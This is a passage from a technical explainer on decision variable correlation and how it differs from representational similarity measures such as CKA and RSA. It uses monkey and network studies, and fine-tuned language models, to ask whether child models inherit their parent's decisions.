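where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors of the two classes and Σ is the covariance matrix within a class, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together. Suppose two unrelated components are both one unit higher on average for positive reviews, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and the second a standard deviation of 2. LDA then gives the second component a quarter of the first one's weight, because its variance is four times as large. If each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix, no other classifier, linear or not, can separate the classes better.

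Each model gets its own components and axis, so the two models can differ in number of units or in design. Comparing two networks took about 30 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor once the researchers had the activations.

The result is the correlation between the decisions that two ideal linear decoders would make from the two models' activations, so Qian and colleagues call it a measure of representational similarity. It describes the models' own decisions only if their output layers use the activations in much the same way as the decoders, which a researcher has to check separately.

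### Why each class needs its own correlation

The two models' decision variables would correlate across a whole data set even if the models had nothing in common except that both classified most reviews correctly. Both give high values to most positive reviews and low values to most negative ones, so the class label alone is enough to produce a correlation.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose the two classes are equally large, both models have the same sensitivity d′, and their decision variables have a correlation of ρ within each class. In units of the standard deviation within a class, the class averages lie at d′/2 and −d′/2. The difference between the classes therefore adds d′²/4 to each model's variance and to the covariance between the models, which gives

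pooled correlation = (ρ + d′²/4) / (1 + d′²/4)

The pooled correlation between two models rises with their accuracy, even when the models are unrelated within each class (ρ = 0). In that case, it is 0.5 when d′ is 2, which corresponds to 84% accuracy with an unbiased criterion, and 0.8 when d′ is 4, which corresponds to 98%.

The five invented film reviews from the first section show the same problem. Child B gave the same answers as its parent but ordered the reviews differently within each class. Across all five reviews, the correlation between its decision variables and the parent's is 0.42, which looks like moderate inheritance. For the three positive reviews alone it is −0.63, and for the two negative ones it is −1. Child A, which has the parent's decision variables and a stricter criterion, has a correlation of 1 in both classes. Two or three reviews are far too few for an estimate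 (two items always give a correlation of 1 or −1 unless there is a tie), but the example shows how pooling the classes can reverse the sign of the correlation.

### Correcting for noise

A decision variable computed from activations is only an estimate. Electrodes in a monkey's brain record a small sample of its neurons, and those neurons respond a little differently each time the monkey sees the same picture. Independent noise in two sets of measurements pulls their correlation towards 0, so even two identical brains would have a measured DVC below 1. A network has no recording noise, but its estimated decision variable still depends on which units are included.

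Qian and colleagues correct for this by splitting each observer's neurons or hidden units into two halves and computing a decision variable from each half. The less the halves of one observer agree with each other, the noisier its decision variable must be. In the mathematical version, each half of observer A contains the same true signal, s, plus its own error, e:

A₁ = s_A + e_A₁

A₂ = s_A + e_A₂

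Because the errors are unrelated, the covariance between the halves is just the variance of the signal. The correlation between them, known as the reliability, is therefore the share of the variance that comes from the signal:

R_A = var(s_A) / (var(s_A) + var(e_A))

Observer B has a reliability R_B of the same form. Now compare a half of A with a half of B. Their errors are unrelated too, so their covariance is the covariance of the two signals, ρ × sd(s_A) × sd(s_B), where ρ is the true correlation. Dividing by the standard deviations of the noisy measurements gives

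measured correlation = ρ × √(R_A × R_B)

and therefore

ρ = measured correlation / √(R_A × R_B)

There are four ways to pair a half of A with a half of B, and the method uses the geometric mean of the four correlations, which is the fourth root of their product. Suppose they are 0.50, 0.46, 0.49 and 0.47, with a geometric mean of 0.48, and that the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.75. Then

ρ = 0.48 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.48 / 0.775 = 0.62

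Halving the units makes each estimate noisier, but this lowers the measured correlation and the reliabilities together, so the formula needs no further adjustment.

The correction is exact only if both halves of each observer's data carry the same signal plus errors of equal variance. The errors must also be unrelated to the signals, to each other within an observer, and to the other observer's errors. If the halves of one observer's data share some of their error, the reliability is too high and the correction too small. If the two observers share some of their errors, the corrected correlation is too high.

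The last assumption can easily fail for a parent and child. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so each unit in the child is a retrained version of one unit in the parent and probably keeps some of its quirks. Suppose fine-tuning left the child completely unchanged, and its units are split in the same way as the parent's. Two of the four correlations between parent and child are exactly 1, because they compare a half with its own copy. If the reliability is 0.8, the other two are 0.8 each. The geometric mean is 0.89, and the corrected DVC is 0.89/0.8 = 1.12, which is impossible for a true correlation. Correlating only halves that contain different units would avoid this and give the correct value of 1.

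### Forty-three networks and two monkeys

Qian and colleagues used existing recordings from two adult macaques. The animals had looked at 3,200 pictures of objects against natural backgrounds, 400 for each of eight classes: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. They did not have to make any decision about the pictures. Electrodes recorded from two areas of the visual cortex, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes later in visual processing and is important for recognising objects. The researchers used 100 neurons from each monkey and averaged each neuron's response over 50 showings of the same picture. LDA distinguished pairs of classes with 94% accuracy from the V4 responses and 92% from the IT responses.

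The study showed the same pictures to 43 networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection. The networks ranged from AlexNet, which classifies 57% of ImageNet test images correctly, to a version of EfficientNet that reaches 85%. The activations came from the penultimate layer, just before the layer that scores the classes.

The DVC between the two monkeys was 0.57. It was 0.63 for V4 alone and 0.41 for IT alone. Between a network and a monkey it averaged 0.29 ± 0.05, about half the value for the two monkeys. The networks resembled one another roughly as much as the monkeys did. In 2020, networks had seemed far more alike than people when measured by kappa, partly because kappa is sensitive to accuracy and bias.

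Across the 43 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy resembled the monkeys less, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and DVC with the brain. An influential hypothesis had predicted the opposite, and earlier work using a different measure, Brain-Score, had supported that hypothesis. Thirteen networks trained on larger or more varied datasets, including CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, had an average DVC of only 0.24 ± 0.05 with the monkeys.

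The correlation does not show that accuracy itself matters, because design, size and training recipe changed along with accuracy, and any of them could have produced the trend. The least accurate networks in the study are mostly older or very small designs, such as AlexNet and SqueezeNet, while the most accurate are newer ones, such as ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2. The comparison with monkeys uses only one pair of animals, so the 0.57 could be unusually high or low for macaques. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the small number of animals and neurons, and add that the objects may not have mattered to monkeys as they do to people.

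The result most relevant to inheritance is that networks from the same family had clearly higher DVCs with one another than networks from different families. A family here is a group of networks, such as the ResNets, that share a basic design but differ in depth, width or similar settings. When Qian and colleagues mapped the networks by their DVCs, the families formed visible clusters. Each of the 43 networks appears in 42 of the 903 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁶ exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

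The result still shows that DVC can detect a known relationship between models. Those models were related by design and training procedure, however, because networks of different depths or widths cannot share one set of weights. A high DVC between a base model and its fine-tuned version could therefore come partly from their common architecture. Comparing the base model with an unrelated model of the same design would help separate the effect of architecture from that of inherited weights. The study also included nine networks that other developers had fine-tuned to resist deliberately misleading images, and these bear more directly on what fine-tuning changes.

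### How much the settings matter

Qian and colleagues tested whether their results depended on choices in the procedure. The negative trend between accuracy and resemblance to the monkeys remained when they used 10 or 50 principal components instead of 25. It also remained when they correlated the ranks of the decision variables instead of their values, which limits the influence of extreme items, and when they used a version of LDA that shrinks the estimated covariances to make them more stable.

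Qian and colleagues also tried other ways of finding the decision axis for the two monkeys. Two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, gave DVCs close to the one from LDA, and repeating the analysis with new random halves of the neurons changed the estimates little. A support vector machine with curved boundaries and a small neural network gave significantly lower DVCs. The researchers suggest that these nonlinear decoders overfitted to accidental features of each monkey's data. This is plausible with so few neurons and pictures, but the lower DVCs could also mean that the monkeys' representations differ in ways that only a nonlinear decoder can use.

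A third monkey, from a separate data set, provided a partial replication based on the responses of 168 neurons, pooled over four sessions, to natural images. Across a representative subset of the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and DVC with this monkey was −0.84, so the negative trend is not limited to the first two monkeys or the images they saw. No other monkey in this data set had enough usable neurons, so the data could not provide a second estimate of how much monkeys resemble one another.

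In the most revealing check, Qian and colleagues replaced one of the observers with the images themselves. They treated raw pixel brightness values as a network's activations and fitted an LDA axis to them. This classifier distinguished pairs of classes with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they plotted its weights for chairs and cars, the outlines of the objects were visible. The DVC between the pixels and the monkeys was 0.15 for one animal and 0.20 for the other.

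Pixels involve no learned visual processing, yet their DVC with the monkeys is more than half the networks' average of 0.29. Some of the agreement between observers may therefore come from simple image properties that any system would pick up. Qian and colleagues suggest repeating the test with more complex and varied images. A study of language models could include a similar baseline, such as a classifier that only counts the words in each review. If a parent's DVC with its child were no higher than its DVC with the word counter, there would be little reason to attribute the child's ordering to its parent.

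### What the correlation leaves out

DVC ignores the criterion. A correlation does not change when a researcher adds a constant to one of the variables or multiplies it by a positive number. If a child's decision variable is

z_child = a × z_parent + b

with a greater than 0, its DVC with the parent is 1 for any a and b. Yet a large positive b, with the cut-off left where it was, would make the child answer "positive" to nearly everything.

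DVC also ignores how far apart the classes are, because the correlation is taken within each class. Suppose again that a parent has 70% accuracy and its child has 90% and keeps all the parent's correct answers. Fine-tuning could produce this whole improvement just by moving every positive review up by about 0.76 standard deviations and every negative review down by the same amount. Kappa can't exceed 0.41 for this pair, but the DVC would be 1, because the order within each class would be exactly the parent's. DVC describes what the child kept better than kappa does, but it doesn't show that the child is much better at the task.

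A full description therefore needs each model's d′ and criterion as well as the DVC. In their 2026 abstract, Qian and colleagues also consider these quantities together to describe two observers' decisions more faithfully than a single agreement score. For a parent and child, d′ and the criterion are easy to calculate from the proportions of "positive" answers in each class.

DVC also ignores everything in the representation that lies off the decision axis, because the projection z = w · h keeps only an item's position along w. During fine-tuning, a child may learn to represent a review's length, its language or the director it names quite differently from its parent, but the DVC stays at 1 if both models still order the reviews the same way along their decision axes. Fine-tuning may also alter only the small part of the activations that separates positive reviews from negative ones, in which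 case the DVC will fall although the two representations are almost the same.

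## How decision agreement differs from representational similarity

Most methods for comparing neural networks measure representational similarity, which is how alike two sets of activations are overall, rather than along a single decision axis. They count similarities whether or not those matter for a particular decision. Researchers often use these methods to see how far fine-tuning has moved a model from its parent.

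### Four measures of overall similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances between items. For each model, the researcher calculates how far apart the representations of every two items are, and then correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA = correlation, over all pairs of items i and j, of d_parent(i, j) with d_child(i, j)

400 film reviews form 79,800 pairs. Versions of RSA differ in the kind of distance and correlation they use. For example, *Exploring Similarity Between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used rank correlation to compare language models with electrical recordings from people's brains. With straight-line distances, RSA is unaffected by rotations and reflections of the activation space, shifts of all items by the same vector, and rescaling of all activations by the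 same factor.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the usual choice for neural networks. Let X be a table of the parent's activations, with one row per item and one column per activation, and let Y be the same table for the child. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Apart from a constant factor, YᵀX contains the covariance of each of the parent's activations with each of the child's. CKA therefore adds up the squared covariances between the models and divides the total by the largest value it could have. The result lies between 0 and 1. CKA ignores the same transformations as RSA with straight-line distances, but it changes if one direction is stretched more than the others.

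Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the parent's activations and the weighted sum of the child's that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common summary is the average of the squared correlations. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the activations leaves this score unchanged, even if it stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a feature with tiny variance counts as much as one with large variance.

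Linear predictivity is the share of the variance in one model's activations that a linear regression on the other model's activations can explain. Invertible linear transformations of the predicting model's activations don't change the score if the regression does not penalise large weights. Swapping which model predicts the other can change it.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a model represents each film review with only two features. Feature a tracks length and has a variance of 99, and feature b tracks sentiment and has a variance of 1. Length is unrelated to whether a review is positive, and the two features are uncorrelated. Half of b's variance is between positive and negative reviews, and half is within each class. Classifying reviews by b therefore gives a d′ of 2, or 84% accuracy.

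Child C keeps the parent's length feature exactly, but fine-tuning has replaced the sentiment feature. The new b separates the classes just as well as the old one but varies independently of it within each class. This could happen if the parent relied on a review's wording and the child learned to rely on a mark out of ten at the end. The covariance between the two models is 99 for a and 0.5 for b, so

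CKA = (99² + 0.5²) / (99² + 1²) = 9,801.25 / 9,802 = 0.9999

Linear discriminant analysis gives no weight to *a*, because *a* has the same average in both classes. The decision variable in each model is therefore *b*, and the DVC is 0.

Child D keeps the parent's sentiment feature exactly, but its large feature now tracks something unrelated to length, such as the number of actors named in the review. The covariance with the parent is 0 for the large feature (a) and 1 for the sentiment feature (b), so CKA is 1/9,802, or about 0.0001, while the DVC is 1.

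| Measure of agreement with the parent | Child C (same length feature, new sentiment feature) | Child D (new large feature, same sentiment feature) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| CCA (average squared correlation) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| DVC | 0 | 1 |
| Same answer, with unbiased criteria | 73% of reviews | 100% of reviews |

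RSA, CKA and linear predictivity all rate the child model that doesn't share the parent's sentiment decisions as more similar to the parent than the one that does. CCA barely distinguishes between the two children because it gives both features equal weight.

A child can therefore keep nearly all of its parent's variance and still decide differently, so a high CKA with the parent does not show that it inherited the parent's strategy. Because CKA squares the covariances, it would still be about 0.99 for Child C even if the difference in variance were less extreme, with a having only nine times the variance of b. Tigges and colleagues showed, by erasing a single sentiment direction, that real models can also rely on a small part of the representation for a decision.

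In the extreme case where a child differs from its parent only in its output layer, every measure in the table except the share of matching answers is at its maximum, whatever the new output layer does. This includes a DVC calculated with fitted readouts.

### Similarity as agreement averaged over tasks

Overall similarity and decision agreement are mathematically related. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) represent a task as a list of target values, one per item, such as +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. They fit the best linear readout of these values to each model's activations, with a penalty on large weights or large outputs. To measure how well the two readouts agree on the task, they multiply the readouts' outputs item by item and sum the products. Averaged over many random tasks and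 scaled to a maximum of 1, this agreement equals linear CKA if the penalty applies only to the weights, and the average squared correlation from CCA if it applies only to the outputs.

The choice of penalty determines the decision axis. For two equally large classes, the readout implied by CKA points from one class average to the other:

w ∝ μ₁ − μ₂

The readout implied by CCA also corrects for how the activations vary together and points in the same direction as the axis from linear discriminant analysis. DVC can therefore be seen as a single-task version of CCA, except that it correlates the outputs within each class.

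CKA is misleading for Child C because it averages over random tasks. In a random task, the reviews labelled +1 will by chance be slightly longer or shorter on average than the others. CKA's readouts then depend heavily on length because length has such a large variance, and the parent and child agree about length. Sentiment is only one of a vast number of possible tasks, so disagreement about it hardly affects the average.

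The result depends on the assumption that target values for different items are uncorrelated. In real tasks they are correlated. For example, two reviews with similar wording usually have the same label. Harvey and colleagues suggest instead using fixed targets that suit the networks being compared. They also show how to calculate the highest and lowest agreement over all tasks of a given size, which would be more informative than the average for someone worried about a particular kind of failure.

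Averaging over tasks is also the best argument for overall measures. DVC requires a labelled test set for every decision of interest, and a high DVC on film reviews gives no information about medical questions. Overall measures need only a collection of inputs, so a developer can use them before anyone has decided how the child will be used, or to find the layers that fine-tuning has changed most.

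### When similarity guarantees agreement

If CKA is exactly 1, one representation is a rotated, shifted or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and linear discriminant analysis recovers the same decision variable from both, apart from its scale and zero point. The DVC is then 1 for every task. A CKA slightly below 1 does not guarantee this, as Child C shows.

*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance between representations that bounds how much two models' fitted predictions can differ, even on tasks that nobody has chosen yet. It scales each representation to a total variance of 1 and fits the predictions by ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights by an amount λ. The root-mean-square difference between the two models' predictions over items is at most this distance for every task whose target values have a mean square of at most 1,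 which includes any labelling of items as +1 and −1.

This ceiling on the difference between predictions also sets a minimum DVC. Suppose that two classes are equally large, and that the two models' predictions have standard deviations of s₁ and s₂ within one of them. The mean squared difference between the predictions in that class is at most 2D², since the class contains half the items. The correlation between two variables is

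ρ = (s₁² + s₂² − variance of their difference) / 2s₁s₂

and s₁² + s₂² is never less than 2s₁s₂. Therefore,

DVC ≥ 1 − D² / (s₁s₂)

If D is 0.05 and both standard deviations are 0.25, the DVC is at least 0.96. The guarantee holds only if the readouts are linear, both models use the same λ, the items are like those used to calculate D, and D is small compared with the spread of the predictions.

The last condition is easy to overlook. For the parent and Child C, D is 0.61 when λ is 0.01, which correctly indicates that the models may disagree on some tasks. When λ is 1, D falls to 0.012 and the models appear almost identical, but the stronger penalty has also shrunk the sentiment predictions, whose standard deviation within each class is about 0.005. The minimum DVC is negative for both values of λ, so D guarantees nothing about how these two models order reviews.

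Harvey and colleagues proved a related result for the Procrustes distance, the distance that remains after rotating or reflecting one set of representations to match the other as closely as possible. If this distance is small, the average difference between the two models' readouts must be small too. But the readouts can also agree closely on average when the distance is large, especially if the representations differ along many dimensions. Because the result concerns an average over tasks, it doesn't show whether the models agree on any particular decision.

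### The same function from different representations

Low similarity is equally hard to interpret, because a network can compute the same function in many ways. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The first layer turns an input x into a representation h = W₁x, and the second turns h into an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q,

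W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

so the network can replace h with Qh and still give the same output for every input. Unless Q is just a rotation or reflection, the distances between items will usually change, and so will RSA and CKA.

A network's representations can change greatly without changing its decisions. Braun and colleagues constructed a solution to a simple classification task in which the representations of the items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. They also altered a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

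In further simulations, networks drifted at random among equally good solutions. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones. Linear predictivity depended mainly on what type of solution each network used, and only slightly on whether the functions matched. RSA reliably indicated function only when an additional constraint, such as minimizing the sum of the squared weights, left each function with a single possible pattern of similarities between items. Robustness to random noise in the weights also requires representations to be determined by the task, but good performance on new data does not.

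These results show that two models can have different representations and still make the same decisions, so a difference in representation does not by itself imply a difference in decisions. They don't show that fine-tuning usually produces such pairs. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, and nothing in ordinary training pushes its activations into an arbitrary shape. With all the activations available, linear discriminant analysis gives the same decision variable before and after the change from h to Qh. DVC can change in practice, however, because its first step discards the lowest-variance components, and Q can alter which components those are.

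*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an attempt to produce language models that worked differently by training them with an objective based on CKA. The models satisfied the objective, but their predictions barely changed. This shows that a language model's CKA can change while its behaviour does not, although optimising a measure directly is a harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning.

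### Comparisons in practice

In real data, DVC and overall similarity are often correlated. Qian and colleagues applied RSA to the same monkey recordings and image networks that they had compared with DVC. Pairs with a higher DVC also tended to have a higher RSA score, whether the pair was two networks or a network and a monkey. A version of RSA that compared whole categories reproduced their finding that more accurate networks resemble monkeys less. This overlap is unsurprising, since much of the variance in an image classifier's final layers probably comes from differences between objects.

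To separate the two measures, they then simulated two observers, keeping the correlation between their decision variables fixed while adding shared fluctuations unrelated to the task. RSA rose quickly and then levelled off as these fluctuations came to dominate the representations, while DVC barely changed. They call the comparison preliminary, and the difference follows from how the simulation was set up. It is relevant to fine-tuning because a parent model and its fine-tuned child are likely to share much that is unrelated to any one task.

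In language models, CKA can even be higher when answers differ. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 instruction-tuned models on 800 reasoning problems. CKA between two models averaged 0.951 on problems where their answers differed and 0.906 where they matched. It was highest, at 0.959, when both models were wrong. The study did not compare base models with their fine-tuned versions, and the sets of problems differed in difficulty and probably in size, both of which can affect CKA. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with using CKA as a proxy for agreement.

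In one study, networks with random, untrained weights had a higher average CKA with one another (0.864) than trained networks did (0.612). A high CKA therefore needs to be compared with a baseline before it can count as evidence of learned similarity, let alone inheritance.

CKA also depends on the number of items. If two unrelated models each have p independent activations with equal variance, their expected CKA on n items is roughly p/(p + n). With 4,096 activations, this is 0.96 for 150 items and 0.80 for 1,000. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a raw CKA from a short list of prompts can still be misleadingly high.

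Several recent studies comparing base language models with their fine-tuned versions broadly agree on where the changes occur. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports that, as measured by CKA on 150 prompts, fine-tuning preserved the early layers and changed the third-to-last layer most. The pattern across layers was almost the same for paraphrased prompts and for three separate fine-tuning runs. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational because it shows where the change in behaviour might originate, but doesn't establish that it originates there.

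Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, also found the largest changes in representation near the output. They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They then estimated each connection's contribution to the right answer in the fine-tuned models by calculating the effect of replacing its signal with one from a corrupted input. The layers whose attention patterns had changed most were often not the ones that contributed most to the answers, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance for a decision.

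Representational similarity weakly predicts some aspects of behaviour. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trained versions of Llama-3-8B on text augmented for particular parts of speech, such as nouns or verbs. Models with a lower final-layer CKA to the base model tended to fit their new training text better and predict held-out text worse. The rank correlations had magnitudes of about 0.38 and 0.35, so CKA explained little of the variation in behaviour. Losses on whole texts also can't show whether the same individual cases are difficult for both the base model and its fine-tuned version.

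The strongest evidence in favour of CKA comes from changing a model's prompt rather than fine-tuning it. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tested 17 models with 20 system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a user's request. It used CKA to measure how far through each network's layers the prompts altered its representations. Models with deeper changes also varied more in the wording of their outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This correlation is strong, but it concerns how much different models respond to prompts, not whether a model and its fine-tuned version agree on a given item.

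*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides more direct support from separately fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model. Pairs that were less similar on a variant of CKA also had higher loss barriers, meaning performance worsened more along a straight line between their weights. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models function differently. But a loss barrier measures function only indirectly, because two models with a high barrier between them can still give the same answers.

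CKA between a parent and child model would be easier to interpret alongside an estimate of training noise. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) estimated this noise by comparing two models trained on the same data in the same order but with different random seeds. In a test of inheritance, siblings fine-tuned from the same parent with different seeds could provide the estimate. If their CKA with each other is about as low as their CKA with the parent, much of the apparent effect of fine-tuning could be noise. Measuring DVC between the same siblings would provide a baseline for that metric too, and would show whether their ordering of individual cases is more stable than their representations.

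## Telling inheritance apart from convergence and shared difficulty

A base model and its fine-tuned version may rank film reviews similarly even if the fine-tuned model did not inherit that ranking. Some reviews are hard for every model. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same text, and some researchers argue that capable networks develop similar representations of the world regardless of their origins. A researcher needs to know how much two unrelated models would agree before attributing agreement to inheritance.

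Shared difficulty is enough to produce some agreement. Suppose that 50 of 100 reviews are easy and 50 are hard, and that two unrelated models each get 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right, with independent errors within each group. The models will be both right or both wrong on about 70.5 reviews, but kappa's chance baseline for two models with 75% accuracy is only 62.5. Kappa is therefore (0.705 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.21, although the models have nothing in common except lower accuracy on the same 50 reviews.

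### Errors that unrelated language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard with 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 14,042 questions, they matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% at random. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of the Helm pairs exceeded the random level.

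Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores differences in difficulty between questions.

They also used regression to see which pairs agreed most. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to the predicted agreement and a shared base architecture about 8. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rose by 5 points. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, while the same increase in accuracy added 13.5. Developer and architecture are only stand-ins for ancestry, since two models can share both without sharing any weights. But the Helm result suggests that a comparison with a much weaker unrelated model would exaggerate inheritance. Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate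 models make more similar mistakes, which is another reason to compare models of similar accuracy.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because any error in the shared human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction. If two models' errors were independent and the human's errors were just as large, the differences would still correlate at 0.5.

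*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 language models all got the same 160 questions wrong in MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style benchmark with more than 12,000 questions. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100% across the 160 questions. When every model gives the same wrong answer, the cause could be a tempting option, a mistake common in the models' training text, or an error in the answer key.

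### How far representations converge

Unrelated models may also agree for reasons other than difficulty and overlapping data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among the 78 vision models it compared, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations.

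They then compared language models with vision models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the image's nearest neighbours in the vision model's activation space and the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model's. The score, called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates weak alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

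Huh and colleagues suggest several causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and deep networks tend to learn simple solutions. If these causes are real, agreement between unrelated models will rise as models improve, and no fixed value of DVC can serve as a threshold for inheritance. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that perform many tasks well, because a specialised system may find shortcuts. In their data, versions of the image-and-caption model CLIP became less aligned with language models after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

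Later researchers disagree about how much convergence there is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "already overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the evidence is a by-product of network size. Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance when there are few items. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best-matching pair, which also raises scores by chance.

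Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items in one model, so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption, and then searching again for the best pair of layers. They repeat both steps many times to find the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score has the same form as kappa, with this threshold in place of the expected agreement and negative values set to 0.

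Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are neighbours, and finds little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry.

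This correction is useful for any comparison of a parent and child, but it can't remove the effect of shared difficulty. Shuffling breaks every connection between how two models treat the same item, including any that arises because the item is hard for both. A corrected score above 0 therefore shows only that the models agree more than they would if they treated each item independently.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with a much larger collection of pictures. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for one vision model and one language model. A car's nearest neighbour in a small collection may be the only other car, but when there are many cars, the vision model may pick one in the same pose while the language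 model picks a caption about the same make. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) counters that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of millions than in a collection of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues accept that the test becomes stricter, and they found that overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The remaining dispute is whether convergence requires agreement on such close neighbours.

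*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that only local structure converges. The study connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction for chance, these networks also became more alike as models grew. Agreement fell sharply when the lengths of the links had to match too. At a setting where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight by about 60%, the score fell to 35% of its original value. The study used the same 1,024 captioned images and largely the same models as Gröger and colleagues, so it reinterprets their evidence more than it adds to it.

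The distinction between broad categories and the order within them matters most for tests of inheritance. DVC is computed within each class, so agreement about which reviews are positive can't raise it. If unrelated models agreed only about categories, their DVC would be near 0. But two unrelated language models are more alike than a language model and a vision model, so their DVC may well be substantial. Convergence is also incomplete within a single field. Qian and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained on the same images and found that networks from the same family agreed most. These findings don't give a baseline for any particular parent and child, so a researcher has to measure one.

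### Comparisons that separate the explanations

A sound test compares the parent–child DVC with the DVCs of several other pairs on the same items. Each comparison tests a different alternative explanation.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Parent and an unrelated model as accurate as the child | Any two models this capable would agree as much |
| Siblings fine-tuned on different data | Similar fine-tuning data made the children alike |
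| Parent and another base model given the child's fine-tuning | The fine-tuning data would produce this ordering from any capable base model |
| Parent and a network trained from scratch on the task | The task data and architecture are enough to produce this ordering |
| Children fine-tuned in the same way with different random seeds | A low parent–child DVC reflects chance variation between training runs |

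The most informative design fine-tunes two base models, A and B, on each of two datasets, 1 and 2, to produce four models, A1, A2, B1 and B2. Suppose the DVC is 0.75 between A1 and A2, 0.60 between A1 and B1, and 0.50 between A1 and B2. Compared with A1 and B2, which share neither base model nor fine-tuning data, sharing a base model raises the DVC by 0.25 and sharing fine-tuning data raises it by 0.10. If the DVC had been higher between A1 and B1 than between A1 and A2, the fine-tuning data would have mattered more than the base model.

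Even this design does not fully separate the effect of inherited weights from that of shared pretraining data. A1 and A2 are both fine-tuned from A, so they share its pretraining data, but B may have been pretrained on different text. The ideal second base model would have the same architecture and pretraining data as A but a different random initialization. Any extra agreement between A1 and A2 would then have to come from the inherited weights.

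Training from scratch is practical for small classifiers. But a large network trained only on film reviews would learn little about language, and its low accuracy would make it a poor comparison for the child. If it did reach the child's accuracy and had the same DVC with the parent as the child does, inheritance would not be needed to explain the child's DVC.

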